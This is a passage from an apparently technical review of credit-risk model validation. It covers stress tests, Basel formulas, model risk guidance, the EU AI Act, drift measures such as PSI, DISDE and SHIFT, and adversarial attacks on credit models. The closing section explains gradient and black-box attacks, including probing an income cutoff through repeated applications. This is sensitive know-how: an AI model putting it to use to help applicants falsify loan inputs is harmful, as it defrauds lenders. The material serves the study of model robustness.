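Neither model uses the borrower's income, so a false income on an application wouldn't appear in the Fed's data. It could still have an indirect effect if it led the bank to give the applicant a higher credit limit, because the Fed's model would use that limit to calculate both the PD and the EAD. An inflated house valuation would affect the mortgage model more directly, since it makes the loan look smaller relative to the value of the house.

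The results depend heavily on what the banks report. Card loss rates range from 9.5% at American Express to 22.7% at Goldman Sachs. All the banks face the same national scenario, so most of the difference must come from the accounts they reported. However, ten banks have the same rate, 17.4%, which suggests that the Fed applied a common rate to at least some of them instead of modeling their accounts individually.

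The Fed's Stress Testing Policy Statement, as republished on the US regulations website CustomsMobile, provides for a high loss rate when the Fed lacks information about a portfolio's true risk. This gives banks a reason to fill in every field, but it doesn't help when someone fills in a field falsely, because no information appears to be missing.

### The one-factor formula

Bank capital rules use a shorter method to convert an ordinary PD into a PD for a bad year. It assumes that each borrower's ability to pay depends on the state of the economy and on personal luck:

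A = √ρ · z + √(1 − ρ) · e

Here z is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and e is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution, so their average is 0, and negative values are bad news. The number ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two borrowers' ability to pay. If ρ is 0, the economy has no effect, and if ρ is 1, only the economy matters.

A borrower defaults if A falls below a threshold. For the average default rate over many years to equal the PD, the threshold has to be Φ⁻¹(PD), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Once z is known, only luck is left to chance, so the probability of default in a year with economic state z is

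PD(z) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ · z) / √(1 − ρ))

Take a borrower with a PD of 2%, and let ρ be 0.15. In a bad year of the kind that happens once in 20 years, z is −1.645. The formula gives Φ((−2.054 + 0.637) / 0.922) = Φ(−1.54), or about 6.2%. A 1-in-1,000 year has a z of −3.09 and gives about 17.6%. The same calculation for a safer and a riskier borrower gives:

| Ordinary PD | PD in a 1-in-20 year | PD in a 1-in-1,000 year |
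|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.8% | 6.7% |
| 2% | 6.2% | 17.6% |
| 10% | 24.2% | 46.3% |

The Basel Committee's capital formula assumes a year so bad that it is expected only once in 1,000 years. For a mortgage with a PD of 2% and an LGD of 25%, the PD rises to 17.6% in such a year, so the capital requirement is 25% × (17.6% − 2%) = 3.9% of the loan. The formula subtracts the 2% because provisions and interest should already cover ordinary losses.

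The result depends heavily on ρ. The Basel Committee sets it at 0.15 for home mortgages and 0.04 for credit cards. At 0.04, a PD of 2% rises to only 7.1% in a 1-in-1,000 year. Nobody can observe ρ directly, so estimates rely on how much default rates have varied in the past.

A downturn raises the PD of safe borrowers proportionally more than that of risky ones. Between an ordinary year and a 1-in-20 year, the PD of the safest borrower in the table rises by a factor of 3.5, and that of the riskiest by 2.4. In 2015, Canals-Cerdá, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and a co-author found the same pattern in credit card data, where a downturn affected prime borrowers proportionally more than subprime ones. The odds of default in the table also rise by different factors (3.6 for the safest borrower and 2.9 for the riskiest), so the change is strictly a mild relationship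 shift rather than a pure default-rate shift, although the order of borrowers stays the same.

### What the stress leaves untested

Because the formula never changes the order of borrowers, it can't test whether a model ranks them correctly. In the income example from the previous section, half of the applicants have a PD of 4% and half have a PD of 12%. If ρ is 0.15, those PDs rise to 11.4% and 28.0% in a 1-in-20 year, and 19.7% of all the borrowers default. A model that ignored income and gave everyone a PD of 8% couldn't rank borrowers at all, so its AUC would be 0.5. Yet the formula would raise its 8% to 20.2%, which is almost the same overall default rate. A supervisor who needed only the total loss could use either model, but a lender that set interest rates with the second one would overcharge its safe borrowers and undercharge its risky ones.

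The formula also doesn't detect false inputs. In case (a) of that example, a fifth of the people who report a high income are lying and have a true PD of 12%. The model gives the whole group a PD of 4%, so the projected default rate in a 1-in-20 year is 11.4%. The actual rate would be 0.8 × 11.4% + 0.2 × 28.0% = 14.7%. The model's estimate is 1.6 percentage points too low in an ordinary year and 3.3 points too low in a bad one. The lender has the same shortfall if the newcomers are honest contractors with irregular pay, so adding a recession to the calculation doesn't help separate the two cases.

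The Fed's test does include fraud, as part of operational-risk losses, which also cover lawsuits and computer failures. These losses total $211 billion in the 2026 results. The Fed projects them from the banks' size, their past losses and the state of the economy. It subtracts them from the banks' revenue and doesn't use them to adjust any borrower's PD. Past fraud losses may well include some from false loan applications, but the calculation doesn't estimate how many of a bank's current borrowers lied or how much riskier they are than their records suggest.

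Another weakness is that the effect of unemployment on defaults is estimated from past data, and a stress scenario changes the unemployment rate but not that estimate. Canals-Cerdá and a co-author found that card models built with little data from the Great Recession of 2007–09 might fail to predict its default rates. Even a long history may not contain the right kind of recession. In 2020, US unemployment rose to nearly 15%, but fewer credit card borrowers defaulted than before, because the government sent households money and lenders let people postpone payments. A model based on the usual effect of unemployment would have predicted a large rise in defaults.

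A stress test is therefore good evidence of how much a bank would lose in a particular recession, assuming that borrowers respond as they did in the past and that the data about them are right. Passing the test doesn't show whether those assumptions hold. Few studies have looked at what happens when a recession and false inputs coincide, and a later section describes one that did.

### A European test that uses the banks' own models

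The European Banking Authority (EBA) coordinates a similar test every two years. The 2025 test covered 64 banks, which would lose a combined €547 billion in the adverse scenario, and their CET1 ratio would fall by 3.7 percentage points. This fall is more than twice that in the Fed's 2026 test, but it doesn't show that European banks are weaker, because the tests differ in their scenarios, the length of the recession and the treatment of income.

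For credit models, the main difference between the EBA's and the Fed's stress tests is who calculates the losses. In the EBA's test, banks project their own loan losses, using their own models under common rules, and supervisors review the results. A bank whose model underestimates the effect of a recession will report smaller losses, which gives banks a reason to prefer optimistic models. The EBA limits this by restricting some of the banks' choices, and banks without a suitable model have to use standard figures from the European Central Bank. The Fed avoids the problem by using its own models, but it learns less about the ones that banks rely on. Both tests assume that the balance sheet stays constant and that the borrower data are true.

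### Publishing the Fed's models

For years the Fed gave only a partial account of its stress test models, and banks complained that they couldn't predict their own capital requirements. These requirements normally depend on the test, because a bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold, is based on the fall in its CET1 ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish full documentation of its models every year and to ask for public comments on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. It released documents on its credit risk models with the proposal.

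The Fed's board gave these changes final approval by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It also decided to average each bank's results over two years. Bao (2026), writing in Chinese for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the averaging will start in 2028. The June 2026 results don't affect capital requirements, which will stay as they are until 2027. The 2026 test mostly used the previous year's models, with a few changes, including one to how the card model treats banks' agreements to share losses with retailers and other partners.

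Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test. Supporters expect them to strengthen it, because outside experts can find mistakes in a published model. Both could be right. A bank that knows the formulas can see which loans the Fed's model treats as safer than they are and make more of them. The Fed would then project losses on those loans that are too low, even though the bank's reports were accurate. This is strategic classification again, with banks in place of applicants.

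### What American guidance asks banks to check

Stress tests cover the whole bank once a year or every two years. American supervisors also publish guidance on model risk for the individual models that approve and price loans. Model risk is the risk of losing money because a model is wrong or misused. For 15 years the main document was a letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

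SR 26-2 describes good practice at several stages of a model's life. Developers may test a model on loans they left out of training and on loans from a later period, and may assess the quality of its inputs. Before a bank uses the model, people with enough independence and expertise should examine its design and assumptions. Afterwards, the bank should compare the model's predictions with what happened, which the agencies call outcomes analysis. It should also monitor whether changes in products, customers or markets have made the model less accurate.

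Outcomes analysis would probably have caught the problem in the income example, because reported high earners defaulted more often than the model predicted. But when a model performs worse than expected, the agencies suggest adjusting it, recalibrating it or building a new one. Those are sensible responses to a recession or a new group of customers, but not to false incomes. SR 26-2 doesn't mention deliberately altered inputs, though a bank could investigate them when it assesses data quality.

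The older guidance, SR 11-7, came closer to a test for adversarial instability because it recommended sensitivity analysis, in which a bank changes a model's inputs slightly and checks how far the output moves. It treated an unexpectedly large movement as a possible sign of an unstable model. The new document is much shorter and doesn't include this recommendation. Banks can still do the analysis, and many probably will, because it takes little effort and they already know how. But it is weaker than an attack experiment, since it usually changes one input at a time and doesn't search for the most damaging combination.

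SR 26-2 also sets no enforceable standards. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. That leaves out many of the lenders most exposed to false inputs, because many online lenders are small or aren't banks.

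The guidance covers ordinary statistical models and most machine learning, including credit models built from decision trees or neural networks. It excludes generative and agentic AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in its version, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that it planned to ask for information about banks' use of these excluded systems. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, so the current American guidance on model risk is less specific to lending than what it replaced.

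### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets legal duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Leaseurope, the trade association of European leasing companies, explains that these include AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or produce their credit scores. Models that score companies and systems that detect financial fraud fall outside this category. A lender's model for predicting default could therefore be high-risk, while its model for detecting false incomes would not count as high-risk under the same heading.

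The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the law in July. The new date for credit scoring and other uses on the same list is 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026) by the law firm Orrick.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system must reach a suitable level of each and keep it up for as long as the system is in use. The developer has to state how accurate the system is and which measures it used, so the developer of a credit model might report its AUC and its calibration. The article then deals with accidental and deliberate problems in separate paragraphs:

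- **Paragraph 4** requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from contact with people or other systems. Backup systems are one suggested remedy. If a system goes on learning after its release, the developer must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future inputs.
- **Paragraph 5** requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to change how a system behaves by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers need measures against corrupted training data and against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong.

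A recession doesn't fit either paragraph very well, because nothing in the system is faulty and nobody is attacking it. It fits better under the general duty to maintain performance over time, which a lender could meet with tests on later loans and regular monitoring, much as in SR 26-2. To meet the duty on adversarial examples, a lender would need something that isn't in the American guidance, such as an attack experiment with a stated threat model.

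The law is less clear about an applicant who overstates their income. The false figure resembles an adversarial example because it is an input designed to produce a wrong answer. But the lender invited the applicant to fill in the form, so the applicant may not be an unauthorised third party, and they haven't exploited any weakness in the model. Making a model less sensitive to small changes would do little about a large false figure, as the stable scorecard in the first section showed. If courts or regulators read the paragraph narrowly, a developer could comply by defending a model against subtle attacks that few applicants could carry out, while leaving it vulnerable to simple false statements on the form.

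Article 15 doesn't set a minimum AUC, an attack budget or a list of features that an attacker can change. European standards bodies are supposed to supply technical detail, and until they do, two lenders could run very different tests and both argue that they had complied. The article covers how well a system holds up against errors and attacks, but it gives no method for telling the two apart once loans have gone bad, so a lender whose losses rise after December 2027 will have to work out for itself which paragraph applies.

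## Tests on later loans and the splitting of a performance drop

An out-of-time test evaluates a model on loans made after those in its training data. Many developers instead use a random split, in which they shuffle all their loans, train the model on most of them and test it on the rest. Both sets then contain loans from every year, so a change between years affects both in the same way and the test can't reveal it.

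Suppose a lender made equal numbers of loans to high earners in 2023 and 2024, and 4% of the 2023 borrowers and 5.6% of the 2024 borrowers defaulted. If the lender splits the loans at random, the training and test sets both have a default rate of 4.8%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. In an out-of-time test, the model is trained on the 2023 loans and predicts a rate of 4% for the 2024 borrowers, but 5.6% of them defaulted. This result is more realistic because a lender can't train a model on loans it hasn't made yet.

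In *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained models on loans from the online lender Lending Club from January 2018 to June 2019 and tested them on loans from July 2019 to September 2020. Adding older loans to the training data raised the AUC on randomly chosen loans from the training period but hardly changed it on the later loans. They also note that the best-known public credit datasets have no dates, which helps explain why researchers relied on random splits for so long.

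### Results on real loans

In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test at the Danish lender Nykredit. They developed three models with data on 129,789 borrowers from August 2017 to December 2019, and held some of these borrowers out of training for testing. They then tested the unchanged models on 177,338 borrowers from January 2021 to December 2024.

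| Model | AUC, same period | AUC, later period |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.890 | 0.882 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| Logistic regression on daily account histories | 0.900 | 0.890 |

A fall of about 0.01 is small for models up to five years old. One likely reason is that their inputs were account balances and credit limits, which the bank records itself and keeps up to date. The performance of a model that relies on what people wrote in their applications may decline faster.

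The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the PD and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), improved from 0.0077 to 0.0063 for the standard logistic regression. The score can improve just because fewer people default, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the model's calibration improved. For example, if everyone has a true PD of 1% and the model predicts 1%, the Brier score is 0.0099. If the true and predicted PDs are both 0.5%, the score is 0.0050, although the model is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

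Results on Lending Club loans are less favourable. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used 1.35 million of these loans, training a model on those from before 2010 and testing it on each year from 2010 to 2018. They compared leaving the model unchanged with three ways of updating it. Calibration error here is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates across groups of loans with similar predicted probabilities of default.

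| Treatment of the model | Average AUC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.608 | 3.5 points |
| Recalibrated every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points |
| Retrained every year on the previous three years | 0.661 | 2.5 points |
| Updated only after large drift | 0.641 | 3.2 points |

Recalibration corrected the PDs somewhat but left the ranking of borrowers almost unchanged, while retraining improved both. The last policy needed only one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years, but Rahman and Tabassum chose its drift thresholds using the same nine years, so it might do worse in later years. Lending Club was also growing quickly, so the retrained models probably had many more loans to learn from, and the benefit of retraining therefore doesn't measure drift alone.

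As described in the first section, a model that Shoeibi and colleagues trained on Lending Club's 2013 loans kept its AUC on the 2016 loans but lost its calibration. To find out what kind of shift was responsible, they added the same number to every borrower's log-odds so that the average PD matched the actual default rate. This cut the calibration error from 7–8 points to 0.5–3 points. A new model trained on 2016 loans had an AUC only 0.008 to 0.016 higher than the old one's. Both results are what one would expect from a default-rate shift.

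They then checked whether their tests would have detected a relationship shift by creating artificial ones in the 2016 data. They changed 1.5%, 4.6% or 9.2% of the outcomes according to borrowers' debts and credit scores. Only the largest change produced a clear signal, and only in one of the three types of model. The tests could therefore have missed a smaller relationship shift in the real data, or a moderate number of false incomes.

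### A competition for stable models

The consumer lender Home Credit made stability the aim of a 2024 competition on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. Medina and Kwong, in *Home Credit Risk Stability II*, describe a dataset of about 1.5 million rows with defaults in about 3% of cases. The organisers calculated each model's Gini coefficient for every week and fitted a straight line through the results. The score was

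score = average weekly Gini + 88 × min(0, a) − 0.5 × (standard deviation around the line)

where a is the slope of the line. A falling Gini lowers the score, but a rising one earns no bonus.

A worse model can score higher under this formula. Suppose a model's Gini falls steadily from 0.70 to 0.60 over 100 weeks, or about 0.001 a week. Its average is 0.65 and the penalty is 0.088, so it scores about 0.56. If a participant deliberately spoiled the early predictions so that the Gini was 0.60 every week, the model would score 0.60. According to a Chinese repost on modb.pro, the organisers responded to criticism of the metric by promising to make the test data more like real use, in which a model has access only to past data.

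### Late and missing outcomes

A lender can't calculate an AUC or a calibration error until it knows who has defaulted, which takes at least a year if the model predicts default within a year. Nykredit's test counted defaults over the same 12 months for every borrower. Many public datasets contain only finished loans, which can distort the default rate.

Suppose that 150 out of 1,000 three-year loans will default, 50 in each year, so the true default rate is 15%. If 100 other borrowers repay in full during the first year, 150 loans have finished by the end of that year, and 33% of those have defaulted. If 450 repay in full instead, 500 loans have finished, and 10% of those have defaulted.

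This may explain some of the large swings in Lending Club's default rate. *CredWise* (2026), a paper on explainable credit assessment, reports rates of 19.7% for 2007–2016, 23.1% for 2017 and 15.8% for 2018. Its dataset has only 56,311 loans from 2018, compared with 169,300 from 2017, which suggests that it omits many loans that were still running. Shoeibi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise in defaults between 2013 and 2016 was real, because their data included only finished loans and lacked both the loans' terms and the dates when the lender last recorded their status.

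The delay in learning loan outcomes also limits how quickly a lender can respond. Rahman and Tabassum's yearly updates use the outcomes of the previous year's loans, but Lending Club's loans run for three or five years, so a real lender wouldn't have known all of those outcomes in time.

Simonetto (2024), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, measured the effect of such delays at the Luxembourg bank BGL BNP Paribas, using data on 1.09 million transactions over 5.6 years. The task was to predict whether the bank would accept or refuse a transaction. Simonetto compared retraining at fixed intervals with retraining whenever a drift detector raised an alarm, first with no delays and then with a 10-day wait for outcomes and a further four weeks before a new model came into use.

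The best retraining schedule scored 0.591 without delays and 0.587 with them, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Simonetto estimates that a difference of that size affects roughly 1,100 transactions. The delays also changed which drift detector was best, so a bank that ignored them could have picked the wrong one. Simonetto found both effects again in Lending Club data. With the delays included, one detector did better with 32 retrainings than a fixed schedule did with 136. Carefully tuning the model before its first use helped even more than retraining. Simonetto's thesis covers drift and attacks on financial models in separate chapters.

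Outcomes are also missing for everyone the lender refused. If a lender relaxes its cut-off, its default rate will probably rise even if the applicants haven't changed. A test on approved loans can't show how well the model ranks the people it turned down. Estimating whether they would have repaid is called reject inference, and it always depends on assumptions because those loans were never made.

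Missing outcomes also make it harder to identify false inputs. In the income example, the lender could rule out a recession because people who reported a low income defaulted no more often than before. A lender that refused everyone who reported a low income would not have had this evidence. It would also have approved the people who lied about their income while refusing honest applicants who were equally risky.

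### The population stability index

Because outcomes arrive late, lenders also monitor the applications themselves. The usual measure is the PSI, which compares how borrowers are spread across bands of a score or feature in two periods. If pᵢ is the share in band i in the old period and qᵢ is the share in the new one, then

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here is an example with five score bands:

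| Score band | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

By custom, lenders treat a PSI below 0.10 as stable, one between 0.10 and 0.25 as a moderate change worth investigating, and anything higher as a major shift. The 0.135 in this example would prompt a review. The portfolio has become safer if band 5 is the safest band and riskier if it is the riskiest, but the PSI is 0.135 in both cases because the formula ignores how risky each band is.

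The cut-offs also don't depend on the number of loans. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of bands and n and m are the numbers of loans in the two periods. With ten bands and 200 loans in each period, that is 0.09, close to the first cut-off. With 100,000 loans in each period it is 0.0002, so even a PSI of 0.01 would be very unlikely by chance.

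The artificial portfolio in the first section showed that the PSI can be large after a harmless change and tiny after a harmful one. A shift in a feature that barely affects the PD can also cause a false alarm. Because the PSI doesn't use outcomes, it can miss a serious problem. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the example of a scorecard for collecting late debts, where the mix of debtors may look stable even though inflation or higher interest rates have made them less able to pay. Checking one feature at a time can also miss a new combination, such as high stated incomes among people with tiny card limits.

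Forrest and Djurovic, who created that artificial portfolio, suggest weighting each change in the mix of borrowers by its effect on the model. The developer calculates in advance how much the scorecard's weights would change if each group of borrowers grew or shrank. In their example, an extra borrower in one group of 100 counts about 120 times as much as an extra borrower in another group of 1,000. This method would reduce false alarms, and a lender could use it before any outcomes arrive. But the early-warning version uses only the mix of borrowers, so it would still miss a relationship shift that left the mix unchanged.

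### Adversarial validation

Adversarial validation compares all the features of old and new loans at once. Despite its name, it doesn't involve an attacker. The analyst removes the repayment outcomes, labels each loan as old or new, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the features. If the classifier's AUC on held-out loans is close to 0.5, the two groups look alike, while an AUC close to 1 means they are easy to tell apart.

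Qian and colleagues got an AUC of 0.968 when they tried to distinguish Lending Club's loans from before and after July 2019. The two samples were very different, but applicants may not have changed as much as this suggests. The study included only finished loans, and about three-quarters of the original loans were still running. The newer loans in the sample had therefore either defaulted quickly or been repaid early, which would make them unusual even if applicants had stayed the same.

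They also used the classifier to improve their credit model. They trained on all the old loans but decided when to stop training by checking the model on the old loans that most resembled new ones. The AUC on later loans rose from 0.724 to 0.733. Some of this small gain may be luck, because they picked the best of 20 settings using those same later loans.

Wang's procedure from the first section estimates how much of a loss in ranking power comes from covariate shift. Wang measures ranking power with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of defaulters and non-defaulters. The procedure uses an old-versus-new classifier to give more weight to old loans that resemble new ones, then recalculates KS. In a simulation where the share of a high-risk group rose from 35% to 75%, KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. The reweighted old loans had a KS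 of 20.7%, so covariate shift explained the whole fall.

In a second simulation, the features stayed the same but the model separated defaulters less well, and KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%. Reweighting the old loans left their KS at 75.4%, so Wang correctly attributed the fall to the model. The old and new features came from the same distribution, so the classifier's AUC should have been near 0.5, but it was 0.644, which Wang treats as close to uninformative. Wang may have measured the AUC on the same loans that trained the classifier, which would overstate it. A lender that made this mistake could infer a covariate shift that had not happened.

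Reweighting also cannot make the old loans resemble those of new borrowers whose features no old borrower had.

### Splitting the loss with DISDE

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this limit by comparing the two periods only where they overlap. Their method is called distribution shift decomposition, or DISDE. Let p(x) be the share of old loans with features x and q(x) the share of new ones. The method defines a shared distribution

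s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where ∝ means "proportional to". Features that are common in both periods get a high weight, and features that are missing from either period get none.

Let R_old(x) be the model's average loss on old loans with features x, and R_new(x) its average loss on new ones. The loss can be any measure of error, such as the squared difference between the PD and the outcome. Write E_old, E_shared and E_new for averages over the old, shared and new mixes of features. The change in the model's loss is then the sum of three terms:

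- **Old-mix term:** E_shared[R_old] − E_old[R_old]
- **Relationship term:** E_shared[R_new − R_old]
- **New-mix term:** E_new[R_new] − E_shared[R_new]

The old-mix term is large if the model already had trouble predicting outcomes for loans with features that both periods share. The relationship term compares old and new loans with the same mix of features, so it measures the effect of a change in P(Y | X). The new-mix term is large if the model does badly on loans with features that were rare or absent in the old data.

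To estimate these terms, the analyst trains the same kind of classifier as in adversarial validation. The classifier gives each loan a probability π of being new. If there are equal numbers of old and new loans, an old loan gets weight π and a new loan gets weight 1 − π. An old loan with π = 0.02 gets very little weight because hardly any new loans resemble it. The weighted average losses on old and new loans estimate E_shared[R_old] and E_shared[R_new].

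Cai and colleagues tested the method on American census data, with models that predict whether someone has a job. They deliberately left education out of the features. A model trained on data from West Virginia was 70% accurate there but only 61% accurate in Maryland. People in Maryland are better educated, so people with the same recorded features had different chances of employment in the two states. DISDE correctly attributed much of the loss to the relationship term. When they added education to the features and retrained the model on the West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

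They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone. Most of the extra loss appeared in the new-mix term, since the training data contained no older people, and collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In another test, the training data included older people but overrepresented young people. The old-mix term was larger in that test, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The terms can therefore help a developer decide whether to reweight old data, collect new data or look for a missing feature.

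### Where false incomes appear in the split

In the income example, a quarter of the low earners report a high income. The model's average squared error rises only slightly, from 0.0720 to 0.0728, but DISDE reveals larger changes that partly cancel. The first row of this table compares loans by stated income alone, in thousandths:

| Features compared | Old-mix term | Relationship term | New-mix term | Total change |
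|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated income | −4.3 | +8.3 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Stated income and card limit | −2.6 | 0 | +3.4 | +0.8 |

The relationship term is positive because people who report a high income now default more often than the model predicts. The two mix terms are negative because more people report a high income, and the model's errors for that group are smaller. The false reports therefore look like both a harmful relationship shift and a helpful covariate shift.

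For the second row, the lender also looks up each applicant's credit card limit, which the model doesn't use. Suppose every true high earner has a high limit and every low earner a low one. The people who lie then have a high stated income and a low limit, a combination that didn't exist in the old data. The shared distribution gives this combination no weight, so the relationship term is zero and the performance drop moves to the new-mix term. The borrowers, their lies and the model are the same in both rows, so only the lender's choice of features determines whether DISDE attributes the drop to a relationship shift or a covariate shift.

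Honest contractors with irregular pay and low card limits would produce the same two rows. A recession that doubled the default rate would also appear mostly as a relationship shift, with a relationship term of +62.3 when the lender compares loans by stated income. Cai and colleagues note that an analyst can define the shared distribution by the outcome instead of the features, which turns DISDE into a test for default-rate shift.

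They say a relationship shift may come from changes in measurement error, changes in people's behaviour or unrecorded causes of the outcome. False incomes are a kind of measurement error, contractors' irregular pay is an unrecorded cause, and a later section describes a change of behaviour in subprime lending. Any of these could produce a large relationship term, so the lender would need other evidence to tell them apart.

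### Finding the borrowers and variables behind the drop

An average can hide a large problem in a small group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, developed a method called SHIFT that searches for groups where a model has become much worse and then for the variables that might explain it. For a group A, it divides the change in average loss into two parts:

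covariate part = E_new[R_old | A] − E_old[R_old | A]

relationship part = E_new[R_new − R_old | A]

The analyst first chooses the smallest group that matters, such as 5% of borrowers, and the smallest increase in loss that matters. SHIFT then tests whether covariate shift has raised loss by more than that amount in any group at least that large, and does the same for relationship shift. There are too many possible groups to test them all, so it uses part of the data to find a likely one. For relationship shift, this group consists of everyone whose estimated loss at the same features has risen by more than the chosen amount. SHIFT then tests the group on a separate part of the data, which prevents the search itself from causing false alarms.

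If SHIFT finds a badly affected group, it looks for an explanation that involves only a few variables. For a relationship shift, it checks whether the new risk could depend on only the old risk and those variables, and it flags the variables if the data don't rule this out. With little data, SHIFT can rule out few explanations, so a flag is a reason to investigate a variable, not proof that it caused the problem.

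Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts whether people have public health insurance. When they moved the model from Nebraska to Louisiana, its accuracy fell by 13.7 percentage points overall and by 19.4 points in a group that made up half of Louisiana's data. Updating the model only for that group, using the demographic variables SHIFT identified, raised the AUC from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 when they retrained the model for everyone. The confidence intervals for the two updated models overlap, so the advantage over full retraining is uncertain.

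Their other case study is closer to the problem of false inputs. A model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital lost 6.1 points of accuracy when moved from an academic hospital to one that serves poorer patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits as a possible explanation for both the covariate shift and the relationship shift. Singh and colleagues suspected that the hospitals defined this variable differently, and found that each had extracted it from its records in a different way. After they corrected this, the test no longer found a significant loss from covariate shift in any group.

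A lender could look for the same pattern in stated income. SHIFT might flag income for both kinds of shift if some applicants lied, but honest contractors could produce the same flags. The hospital researchers confirmed their suspicion by checking how each hospital had produced its data, not by running another test on the same data. A lender could do the equivalent by comparing stated incomes with payslips or tax records.

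## Attack experiments on credit models

In an attack experiment, researchers take a trained model and some loans whose outcomes they know, alter the loans' features within an attack budget, and run the model on both versions. The borrowers, outcomes and model stay the same, so any fall in AUC must come from the altered inputs. In a test on later loans, a fall in AUC combines the effects of everything that has changed since training.

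### How an attack finds a damaging change

The best-known attacks assume a white-box attacker, who can see the model's formula. Let L(f(x), y) be the loss on the prediction f(x) for a borrower with features x and outcome y. Its gradient, ∇ₓL, is the rate at which the loss rises as each feature increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Every feature moves by ε in whichever direction makes the prediction worse. In the five-feature scorecard from the first section, an ε of 0.1 lowers a future defaulter's log-odds by 0.2, which matches the worst case worked out by hand. For a borrower who will repay, every feature moves the opposite way and the log-odds rise by 0.2.

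Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

Here Π pulls any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Repeated steps can help against a neural network, because its gradient varies with the input, but they add nothing against logistic regression, where the most damaging direction is the same for every input. A third method, DeepFool, sets no fixed limit on the size of the change and searches for the smallest one that moves a borrower across the cut-off.

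A black-box attacker can't see the lender's formula but can still learn from its decisions. Suppose a lender approves stated incomes of $50,000 or more. An applicant who is refused at $40,000 and approved at $60,000 can try $50,000, then $45,000, and keep halving the gap, which shrinks to $625 after five such applications. Black-box attackers can also build their attack against a model of their own and hope that it works on the lender's. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers containing 61 attacks, 32 of them black-box. Only five of the papers were about finance.

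Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, extended the halving method to many features at once. Their attack makes random changes until the decision flips, closes in on the boundary by halving, and then moves features back towards their true values one at a time as long as the decision stays flipped. On a set of credit card applications, the attack succeeded 96% to 100% of the time against eight kinds of model, in at most ten rounds. Earlier black-box attacks on the same data succeeded 32% to 86% of the time.

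Those high success rates don't measure how much the application had to change, and almost anyone can get approved by claiming a large enough income. The data also appear to record whether a bank approved each applicant, so the models predict a bank's decisions rather than defaults. A real lender might also notice if the same person applied ten times in a row.

Nearly all the attacks in the review (58 of 61) try to change a model's yes-or-no answer or predicted category. Lenders also use the exact PD, and an attack could distort that without changing any decision. If a lender refuses applicants with PDs above 10%, lowering someone's PD from 4% to 1% doesn't affect approval but reduces the provision by three-quarters. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes attacks of this kind on graph neural networks, which learn from the links between records. The attacker alters the links to make the model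 overconfident or underconfident without changing its predicted categories. The paper doesn't test credit models, but it shows why an attack experiment should report calibration as well as accuracy.

### Changes an applicant could make

Researchers developed many attack methods for images, where an attacker can slightly brighten any pixel. Changes to a loan application are more restricted. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe limits on which features can change, which values are valid, and how features must fit together. For example, an applicant can't change their date of birth, and a yes-or-no field for homeownership can't take the value 0.3.

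The last kind of limit is that related features must be consistent with each other. Suppose an applicant earns $60,000 and pays $12,000 a year on debts, a debt-to-income ratio of 20%. If they claim to earn $85,000, the ratio has to fall to 14.1%. An attack that changes income and the ratio separately might leave the ratio at 20% or cut it to 10%, and a lender could catch either by dividing the debt payments by the claimed income.

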